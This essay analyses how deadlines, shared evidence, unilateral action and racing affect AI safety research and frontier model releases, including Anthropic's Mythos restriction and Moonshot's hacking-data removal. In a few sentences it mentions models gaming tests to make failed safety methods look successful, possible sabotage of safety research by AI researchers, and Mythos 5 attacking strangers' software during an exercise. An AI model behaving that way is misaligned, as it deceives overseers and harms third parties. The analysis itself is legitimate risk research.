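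The table applies Pitsuwan's formulas to one example. The benefit is 0.1 units, each living generation loses 1 unit in every period a disaster lasts, and a dangerous technology has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster in each period of use. Each figure is the highest chance that the technology is dangerous at which people would still use it. A planner weighs the interests of all generations.

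| Who decides | Damage lasts one period | Damage is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation for itself | Between 44% and 61% | Between 22% and 29% |
| A planner who values each period at 90% of the one before | 48% | 7% |
| A planner who values each period at 99% of the one before | 87% | 5% |

If the damage is temporary, the more patient planner is much bolder, because a great many later generations can learn what to avoid from one generation's bad experience. If the damage is permanent, all those later generations have to live with it, so patience makes the planner more cautious. The generations themselves also become more cautious, but not nearly enough. At a 15 per cent chance of danger, they would all go ahead, while both planners would refuse.

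Zollman's case for diversity also assumes that waiting a long time for the right answer is worthwhile because the community will benefit from it for even longer. If a trial could do permanent damage, that same long future is a reason not to run it.

### The cost of delay

Delay also causes harm, some of it just as irreversible. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that AI far more capable than humans might cure most of what kills them. He compares building such a system to dangerous surgery for a fatal heart condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

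In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without this technology. He assumes that with it they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for the rest of their lives, and so live about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once then raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the assumed benefit, and would be 33 per cent if success meant 60 more years instead of 1,400.

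Bostrom does not conclude that society should accept a 97 per cent risk. When he allows safety to improve over time, some delay is often best. That delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is slow. For many settings of the model, he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

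Critics object to both the conclusion and the premises. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he should have much to gain from life-extending medicine, but he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Another objection is that the calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* count only people alive now. In the paper's online discussion, Bostrom replied that he would not defend this as the correct view all things considered, but thought it worth working out as part of a fuller view.

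A rule that Bostrom attributes to a 2021 model by Binder shows how much this restriction matters. Under the rule, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year raises the chance of a successful launch by a proportion larger than the yearly risk from everything else. Suppose a launch now would succeed with a probability of 90 per cent, and a year of safety work would raise this to 90.5 per cent. If humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 per cent, waiting a year raises its overall chance from 90 to 0.999 × 90.5, or about 90.4 per cent. But a person with the 40 remaining years that Bostrom assumes has a yearly risk of death of about 2.5 per cent, so waiting lowers that person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 90 to about 88 per cent. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore disagree about whether to wait, because one counts the survival of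 humanity and the other counts the lives of people now living.

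## Does time pressure favour more diversity or less?

How widely a community shares results and how many approaches it tries at once are separate choices, though they are easy to confuse. In Zollman's basic model they are linked, because sharing less keeps both arms in use. But a real field could publish everything and still fund people to work on different things. Time pressure is usually a reason to share more, but its effect on the number of approaches depends on how much research fits into the time available.

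### Sharing results before a deadline

Sparse networks can be more accurate on hard problems, but large ones are much slower to reach agreement. In Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations with 100 researchers, the cycle was less than one percentage point more reliable than the complete network, but it took an average of 1,977 rounds to reach agreement, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Suppose the community has to agree within 100 rounds. The averages give only a rough idea of how many runs finish by then. The complete network's successful runs took 20 rounds on average, and that average would have been higher if more than a fifth of them had taken over 100. So at least four-fifths of them meet the deadline, and probably nearly all do.

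At a success rate of 0.501, 1,000 pulls of the better arm add about 0.008 nats of evidence on average. A researcher in the cycle sees at most three such results per round, her own and her two neighbours', so in 100 rounds she collects about 2.4 nats. With average luck, that makes an undecided researcher 92 per cent confident in the better arm, but about one in seven will be unlucky enough to still think the worse arm is better. If we pick every third researcher round the cycle, no two of them have seen the same results, and the chance that all 33 favour the better arm is below 1 per cent. The whole cycle will therefore almost never agree in time, so the deadline reverses the ranking.

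If half the cycle's members use the better arm, together they produce about 40 nats of evidence in 100 rounds. That is enough to convince almost anyone, but each member sees only a small part of it. If they all published everything in round 99, they would agree almost immediately. A community can therefore work separately for a while and still meet a deadline, provided the deadline doesn't come sooner than people expect. This fits the finding in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* that networks can do well by growing denser over time.

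What people share also matters. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) simulated groups of ten agents with a fixed 100 rounds to judge whether a hypothesis was true. Every agent received one piece of evidence per round whatever it believed, so these groups, unlike Zollman's, could not stop receiving evidence that might correct them. The paper compared agents who shared their evidence, averaged their beliefs with their neighbours', reported only "true" or "false", or did not communicate.

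When agents read the evidence correctly, passing it on worked best and averaging came second. Suppose each piece of evidence is right only 51 per cent of the time. On average, an agent's own 100 pieces raise her confidence from 50 to about 52 per cent, while adding 100 from each of eight neighbours raises it to about 67 per cent. Groups whose agents reported only "true" or "false" were generally less accurate than groups whose agents didn't communicate. Agents counted every report as new evidence, even when a neighbour was repeating an opinion, and groups often ended up almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong.

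Organisations that are short of time should therefore exchange their evidence as well as their conclusions. This is hard when the evidence is commercially sensitive, as it was in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### How many approaches to try at once

Philip Kitcher's 1990 paper *The Division of Cognitive Labor* considers a community with a fixed number of researchers and two methods for solving the same problem. Adding researchers to a method raises its chance of success, but usually by less and less, so the community often does best to split between the methods even when everyone agrees which is better.

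If every researcher chooses the more promising method, nobody will work on the other one. Kitcher's solution relies on researchers also wanting credit. Each can expect only a small share of the credit for work on a crowded method, so some will prefer a less promising method with fewer rivals. A community whose members also want credit can therefore do better than one whose members care only about the truth.

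Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) examines the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argues that this rule suits society's interests because making the same discovery again adds little. Compared with a scheme that rewarded every success, the rule sends more people to the most promising approach, but it still gives some a reason to try another.

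Researchers in these models know each approach's chances of success from the start and divide up accordingly, so they don't have to learn anything along the way. This makes the argument useful for AI risk, where results may be weak evidence of who is right. But the argument does require researchers to recognise when they have succeeded.

Suppose ten teams are looking for a way to make a dangerous kind of AI system safe before somebody builds it. They have two approaches, at most one of which can succeed. An approach with *n* teams working on it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−0.3*n*)), where *p* is its chance of success with unlimited effort. This is 0.6 for the first approach and 0.3 for the second. The 0.3 in the exponent represents how much one team gets done in the time available.

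If all ten teams take the first approach, the chance of success is 57 per cent. The tenth team adds only 1 percentage point, but would add almost 8 if it were the only team on the other approach. With six teams on the first approach and four on the other, the chance of success is 71 per cent, of which 50 points come from the first approach and 21 from the other.

If the teams have half the time, each gets half as much done, so the 0.3 in the exponents becomes 0.15. The table shows how the best split changes.

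| Time available | All ten on the first approach | Best split | Chance with the best split | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 60% | 6 to 4 | 86% | 26 points |
| Full | 57% | 6 to 4 | 71% | 14 points |
| Half | 47% | 7 to 3 | 50% | 3 points |
| A quarter | 32% | 10 to 0 | 32% | None |

Splitting teams across approaches helps because a crowded approach eventually runs out of useful work, which doesn't happen when time is short. With a quarter of the time, the tenth team adds about 2.2 points whichever approach it joins, so the community loses nothing by concentrating on the better one.

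Competition for credit would not produce exactly these splits. Suppose the teams on the successful approach share a prize equally. With the full time, teams would move until eight were on the first approach and two on the other, which gives a 68 per cent chance of success. With half the time, all ten would choose the first approach, because each could expect 4.7 per cent of a prize there and a team that left could expect only 4.2 per cent. A 7 to 3 split would raise the community's chance of success by 3 percentage points. Competition can therefore eliminate diversity even when the deadline does not justify it, and a funder who wants less promising approaches to survive may have to pay for them directly.

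Recognising success is a more serious problem in AI safety than in most of science, because a model that notices it is being tested can make a useless method look good. Suppose an approach that fails has a 20 per cent chance of looking like a success. If all ten teams work on the first approach, people end up with a real solution 57 per cent of the time and a false one 9 per cent of the time. If the teams split 6 to 4, both approaches may appear to have worked. If people choose at random whenever that happens, they end up with a real solution 64 per cent of the time and a false one 18 per cent of the time. Splitting still makes a real solution more likely, but it doubles the risk of relying on a false one. If people would hold back without a solution but go ahead with a false one, it might be safer to put every team on one approach.

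### Trying approaches in turn

A community with plenty of time can start with the most promising approach and turn to another if that fails. A deadline can leave too little time for this, which is a reason to try more approaches in parallel.

This matters only if an approach takes a certain minimum time however many people work on it. In the formulas above, teams and time are interchangeable. Ten teams that all spent 60 per cent of the period on the first approach and 40 per cent on the other would do exactly as well as six teams working only on the first and four only on the other. But some experiments take months however many people are available, and researchers often need one result before they can design the next experiment.

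Suppose neither approach can produce anything until teams have worked on it for a full period. With two periods, all ten teams can try the first approach and then, if it fails, the other. Their chance of success is about 86 per cent, the same as if they had split 6 to 4 for both periods. With only one period, their chance is 57 per cent if they all choose the first approach and 71 per cent if they split. Splitting therefore gains almost nothing when there is time for two attempts, but 14 percentage points when there is time for only one.

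A deadline favours trying different approaches in parallel when there is time for one serious attempt but not for a second. If there is too little time even for one, it favours concentrating effort on fewer approaches. It also makes slow approaches less attractive, since one that needs five years can't help a community that has three.

### How short is the time?

METR's time horizon, a common measure of AI progress, is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would grow tenfold in a year and about a thousandfold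 in three years, the length of many research grants. A team starting a second three-year project would be working on very different AI systems from those it studied at the start of its first.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is easier to establish than what it implies. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's pace, the horizon grows by that factor in a little over four months, so an error that large would shift a forecast by only about that long. But equal multiples need not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tenfold increase from 3 to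 30 minutes is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own internal work. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, one extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. At the pace of growth in METR's data, a 133-fold increase would take about two years. Naam thinks it would take longer, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations had predicted. He used little if any data from Anthropic, whose models might be further ahead.

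Models also do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own work and none met its standard for employees.

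The evidence from inside Anthropic suggests the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's findings there that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic removed some of the material, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that analysis.

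This is good evidence that AI systems will change a great deal during an ordinary research project, but much weaker evidence about when a system that could cause a catastrophe will arrive.

### When organisations disagree about the deadline

Informed people's forecasts still differ by a decade or more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's report on Anthropic by forecasting a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. In an August interview, the philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, though he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

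These forecasts are about different events. Ord meant AI that could take over the world, and he treats its arrival as the deadline for making AI safe. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explains why a company might automate its research well before then. METR's report moved him strongly towards expecting automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. If he is right to separate the two, there could still be time for safety research even if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027.

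In the ten-team example, someone who expects a quarter of the time would put every team on the first approach, while someone who expects the full time would split them 6 to 4. Someone who is unsure has much more to gain than to lose by splitting the teams. Compared with putting all ten on the first approach, a 7 to 3 split loses about 1 point if time is short and gains 13 if it is not. That split is the best choice for anyone who thinks the two deadlines are equally likely. Even with 90 per cent confidence in the short deadline, an 8 to 2 split is slightly better than 10 to 0.

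Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for the portfolio of work people do together than for what each person does. No single organisation has to hedge against every possible deadline if the field as a whole does.

Suppose two organisations have five teams each, but one expects to have the full time and the other only a quarter of it. The one expecting less time puts all its teams on the first approach. If the other knows this, it can put one team there and four on the neglected approach, which gives the field a 6 to 4 split. If it doesn't know, it might divide its own teams 3 to 2, the ratio it would want for the whole field. The field then has an 8 to 2 split, and if it does get the full time, its chance of success is 68 per cent instead of 71. The organisations can disagree about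 the deadline without much harm, but each needs to know what the other is working on, and they may not if they rarely talk to each other.

Organisations may also disagree about when to stop working independently and pool their results. One that expects the deadline next year will want to pool them now, while another that expects it in ten years may see no need to hurry. If they publish as they go, they avoid this problem but lose some independence.

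People get better evidence about disputed deadlines than about disputed risks of rare disasters. Suppose one group gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and another gives it 10 per cent. Its arrival by then would favour the first group's view with a likelihood ratio of 6, while its non-arrival would give a ratio of 0.44. Either result would be far more informative than the ten quiet years in the earlier example, which gave 0.905. But if the short deadline is right, people will get this evidence only when little or no time is left to use it.

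### If AI speeds up safety research as well

AI can shorten the time available and also help people do more within it. In the ten-team example, the best split depends on how much work each team completes. If AI halves the time but doubles the speed of safety research, that amount stays the same and a 6 to 4 split is still best. If it halves the time and speeds up safety research by only 30 per cent, the best split is 7 to 3, which gives a 58 per cent chance of success, compared with 51 per cent if all ten teams work on the first approach.

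Safety research may lag because reinforcement learning has improved models most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. Only some questions in safety research have measurable outcomes, so AI assistance may draw effort towards approaches that produce them, even when others are more promising. AI assistance could also make teams more alike if they all take advice from the same models, as happened in Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations.

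More AI researchers do not necessarily mean more approaches, because experiments need computing power. A hundred AI teams with enough chips to test only ten approaches could not test a hundred. Davidson thinks that doubling speed without running short of computing power rules out the strongest claims about this bottleneck, but that the bottleneck could still take effect later.

If AI keeps speeding up research, much of the work will happen near the end. For example, if research becomes twice as fast every six months for two years, more than half of it happens in the last six months. A small team that keeps an unpopular approach alive today could give AI researchers something to expand later, even if its own contribution looks small. By then, AI researchers may also be able to try several approaches in turn within months. To rely on this, people would need to know, before the safety research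 was finished, that the AI researchers were not sabotaging it.

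## Whose belief decides when each organisation can build on its own?

In Zollman's model, a researcher with a mistaken view does little harm, and her neighbours still learn from her results. But a mistaken decision to build a frontier system can harm everyone, including the organisations that refused to build it.

In both cases, one hopeful member can act alone. In the story of A to D, D could have kept the new treatment under test, and in AI, one hopeful organisation can build a system that everyone else considers too dangerous.

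### The most optimistic estimate

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study situations in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

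The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The example below applies the mathematics of Bostrom and colleagues to five organisations that could each build a certain AI system.

1. Building the system has the same value for the world whoever does it. The true value is −1, so building is harmful.
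2. Each organisation's estimate is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. An organisation builds if its estimate is above zero. It wants what is best for everyone and has no other motive.
4. One builder is enough to cause all the harm.

An organisation builds by mistake if its error is above +1, and the chance of that is 16 per cent. The chance that all five refrain is 0.84⁵, or about 42 per cent, so the chance that at least one builds is 58 per cent. With ten organisations it would be 82 per cent. In general, if *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*, *V* is the true value and *N* is the number of organisations, the probability that at least one builds is 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

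The system gets built if the highest of the five estimates is above zero, and the highest of five is typically more than one standard deviation too high. This happens even though nobody in the example is reckless or biased, and the estimates are too low as often as they are too high. If the average of the five decided instead, the system would be built only about 1 per cent of the time.

If the organisations' views differ more, so that the standard deviation of their errors is 2, each organisation builds with probability 31 per cent, and at least one of the five builds with probability 84 per cent. The system is as dangerous as before, and the estimates are still centred on the truth. The wider spread also makes some organisations very pessimistic, but they can't offset the very optimistic ones, because even the most pessimistic organisation can only refrain from building. Adding a sixth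 organisation, however pessimistic, would therefore not lower the chance that somebody builds.

Diversity does much less harm when building is a good idea. If the true value were +1, at least one of the five would build more than 99 per cent of the time with either spread. The problem reverses when a project needs everyone's consent. If any of the five could block a project worth +1, there would be a 58 per cent chance of somebody blocking it by mistake. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. With frontier AI, one organisation is usually enough to build, while a pause needs all of them.

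### Shared errors, visible restraint and costs

The figures of 58 and 84 per cent depend on assumptions that real organisations will not meet exactly. The table shows how the figures change when the errors are partly or wholly shared, and when the builder gains or loses something by building.

| Assumption | Chance that at least one of five builds | The same with twice the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 58% | 84% |
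| Half of the variance in the errors is common to all five | 41% | 65% |
| All five make the same error | 16% | 31% |
| Independent errors, and building costs the builder 1 unit | 11% | 58% |
| Independent errors, and building earns the builder 1 unit | 97% | 97% |

Organisations share errors when they rely on the same benchmark or theory. This makes it less likely that somebody builds, because five identical estimates give only one chance of a mistake. That is a weak reason to want shared errors, because when all five organisations are wrong together, none can explain the mistake to the others. Diversity of research is most useful in that situation. Independence helps a field find its mistakes, but it also makes it more likely that some organisation acts on one.

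A high cost helps a good deal, because it deters organisations that are only slightly optimistic. The expense of frontier systems also limits how many organisations can build them. But cost matters less when views differ widely, and a company that expects large revenues may face no net cost. In the bottom row, the builder's private gain exactly offsets the actual harm to the world, so each organisation is equally likely to build or refrain, however widely views differ.

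Bostrom and colleagues add that some organisations might be unable to build only because they thought it a bad idea and never developed the means. The organisations that can build are then more optimistic, on average, than everyone who has considered the question. High costs strengthen this selection effect, since hardly anyone spends billions on a capability they never want to use.

Organisations can also learn from others' decisions not to build. Suppose that projects are worth nothing on average, but that their true values vary as much as the errors in organisations' estimates. An organisation with an estimate of +1 should expect a true value of only +0.5, because part of its high estimate is probably luck. If it then learns that four equally well-informed organisations have each decided against building, it should lower its expectation to about −0.5 and not build either.

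An organisation can reason in much the same way without hearing from the others. Its decision changes the outcome only if all the others have held back, so it should ask what the project would be worth in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate each organisation should require before it acts, if the others follow the same rule. The threshold is 0 for one organisation, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. With four organisations, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that somebody builds the harmful system from 50 per cent to 9 per cent, while a system with a true value of +1 still gets built 94 per cent of the time.

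This remedy works only if organisations regard one another as equally good judges. An optimist who thinks pessimists have misunderstood the technology will learn little from their restraint, and years among like-minded colleagues may make an optimist more likely to think this. Restraint is also informative only when it reflects a judgement about the danger, not a lack of money, chips or a licence.

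The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not support the worry. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much recognised progress came from dissenters whose contemporaries would have stopped them, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. History is a fair argument against general conformity, but it is a weaker guide to catastrophe, because a civilisation can look back on its unilateral acts only if none of them destroyed it.

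### Racing

The curse arises among organisations that want only the common good. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the opposite case, in which competitors agree completely about the danger but each wants to win. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system, and they can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more skill counts compared with cutting corners.
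2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety.
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds first.
4. Its system works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.
5. A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's system succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

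Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *es* to it. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by δ/*n*, because it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway and its system is now more dangerous. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, they stay at complete safety.

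With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, teams choose complete safety if there are two of them. If there are five, they choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60 per cent chance of disaster, even though all five know exactly how dangerous their choice is.

In this race, even a pessimist who fully understands the danger has a reason to cut corners, because refusing does little to prevent disaster. If one of the five teams insists on complete safety while the other four stay at a safety level of 0.4, its chance of winning falls from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. The risk of disaster falls only from 60 to 58 per cent, because one of the other four will almost certainly build first.

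The teams' knowledge also affects the probability of disaster. The table shows this probability for μ = 2, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

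Less enmity always reduces the risk. Having fewer teams usually reduces it too, but extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks to catch up. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and merging them into joint projects, which is roughly the opposite of what people who argue for separate organisations recommend.

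They also find that the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. This is consistent with the earlier reasons for sharing evidence, because everyone in the race model already knows how precautions affect the risk, so the teams have no safety results to share. They could only reveal how far ahead or behind they are, and a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Organisations might therefore do well to publish what they learn about dangers but not how much progress they have made, although one result can reveal both.

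### Building because others will

Competition also gives a cautious organisation an argument for building a system that it would prefer nobody built. If others will build it anyway, a careful developer may be able to build it first and more safely.

Suppose a rival's system would carry a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and the cautious organisation's system a 10 per cent risk. If both try to build, the cautious organisation has a 40 per cent chance of finishing first, and the loser stops. When the rival is certain to build, the cautious organisation lowers the overall risk by joining the race, from 30 per cent to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 per cent. The table shows how the comparison changes with the rival's behaviour.

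| What the rival does | Risk if the cautious organisation stays out | Risk if it builds |
|---|---|---|
| Builds in any case, with the same precautions | 30% | 22% |
| Builds in any case, but cuts precautions if it has a competitor, so that its own system's risk is 45% | 30% | 31% |
| Has a 50% chance of building, whatever the cautious organisation does | 15% | 16% |
| Has a 50% chance of building, but is certain to build if it has a competitor | 15% | 22% |

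The argument holds only in the top row. A cautious organisation therefore has to know whether others would build without it and how they would respond if it joined. It must also judge its own safety correctly, and the unilateralist's curse applies to that judgement too. If several organisations each consider themselves the careful one, the one that most overrates its precautions has the strongest reason to join.

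The expectation that others will build can also be self-fulfilling. In the example with five organisations, an organisation that decides against building can calculate a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the other four will decide to build. If every organisation treats a chance that high as a reason to build, all five will build, including those that think the system is harmful.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a version of this choice in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce a chain reaction and an extremely powerful bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first vowed to tell no one, and other scientists who made the same discovery may have done the same. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he spoke to colleagues, which started the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he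 had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos

An organisation that builds first can still choose what to release. In 2026 Anthropic withheld the strongest hacking abilities of its best models from the public but gave them to people who defend computer systems. About 150 organisations received an early version of Mythos from April onwards, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

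In June Anthropic launched Fable 5, for the general public, and Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests, including ones about cybersecurity, to a weaker model, in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic thus withheld help with certain dangerous tasks from the public but released most of the model's other abilities.

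The US government imposed some of the withholding. On 12 June, three days after the launch, an export-control order forced Anthropic to disable both models for all users. The government then allowed it to restore Mythos 5 for a limited group of American organisations, with more than 100 expected to get access (Nordqvist, 2026, *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*). A rival trying to learn from Anthropic's restraint would have to separate the company's judgement from the government's.

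Others soon released strong models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run or modify. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Fable until early the following year.

In cybersecurity, however, Kimi K3 still trailed the most capable US models. The joint British and American tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. But NIST also reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. An attacker could therefore use K3 for tasks that a stronger model might refuse.

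These results suggest that Anthropic's restriction could keep attackers from getting comparable abilities for some months, though probably not for years. K3 was still clearly behind three months after the first organisations got Mythos. By October, Moonshot's next model was much better at hacking than K3, though Moonshot placed it behind the best closed models. Even a short delay can help, because defenders with access can repair flaws before attackers have a tool that finds them.

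Anthropic has used the time to widen access gradually. By November, it had invited organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for the newest Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It also extended access to include verified security teams in the American public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

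Restricting a model to a few customers reduces the harm from widespread misuse, even after others release something similar, but it does nothing about what the model may do on its own, including taking control. Mythos 5 was a restricted model in July 2026, when it attacked strangers' software during AISI's exercise.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and made its weights public in early November. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model or control who uses it, so Moonshot could not restrict access as Anthropic had. Instead, it tried to make the model less capable of hacking. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had seen the model's hacking ability rise steadily during the later stages of training and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed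 both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test in which a model must exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but the model was still far more capable than K3, which had solved 33.3 per cent. It also remained a strong programmer, scoring 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents reported in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent.

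Other developers' releases limit how much this restraint could achieve. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that by Moonshot's count DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. Releasing the full version of K3.1 Pro would have raised the best open-weight score reported by about five points, while the version Moonshot did release left it unchanged.

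On this measure, Moonshot's restraint matters until somebody publishes an open-weight model that scores about 90 per cent. That may happen soon, since DeepSeek was already close and Moonshot's own score had risen from 33 to 81 per cent in about three months. The restraint could stop mattering sooner if someone downloads the model and trains it on security material again. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) notes that outside developers can modify open-weight models, which leaves the original developer less able to monitor them or update their safeguards.

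Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule is sensible for a single company, at least if the closed models' safeguards don't stop attackers, because a weaker model then gives them little they couldn't get elsewhere. But the limit depends on what other companies have released, not on how much harm the model could do. If a closed developer takes an optimistic view of the risk and releases a more capable model, Moonshot's limit rises even if nobody at Moonshot has changed their mind about what is safe.

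## Does sorting people by their views make organisations harder to correct?

An overly optimistic organisation does less harm if it changes course when the results are bad. The fifth premise of the argument for keeping views apart is that organisations will do this, because they will see the results and accept them. But an organisation's view depends on who belongs to it as well as on what its members have learned. If the people who lose confidence leave, the organisation can stay about as confident as before, even though everyone who ever worked there has become more doubtful.

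### A model of organisations that people can leave

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. People who leave usually give up their say, so exit can weaken voice. *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations* (Gieczewski and Kosterina, 2023) turned this argument into a mathematical model.

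One of their examples is Theranos, a start-up that spent years trying to run hundreds of medical tests on a single drop of blood. Many employees and board members arrived enthusiastic, saw how little worked, and left. The board once came close to removing the founder, Elizabeth Holmes. She kept control for many more years because too many of those who had lost faith in her quit before they could form a majority.

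The model works as follows.

1. An organisation uses either a safe policy, which pays every member a known amount, or a risky one, which is either good or bad. A good risky policy produces successes at random times. A bad one never does.
2. People differ only in their priors that the risky policy is good. They all see the same results and update correctly.
3. Anyone can leave at any time for a known payoff outside, and can come back later. While the organisation uses the risky policy, people belong to it only if they expect at least as much from it as they could get outside.
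4. The median member, who has as many members above her in optimism as below, decides whether to continue. A switch to the safe policy is permanent.

A single success proves that the policy is good. Until one comes, all members grow more doubtful and the least optimistic leave, so the decision increasingly falls to those who were most optimistic at the start.

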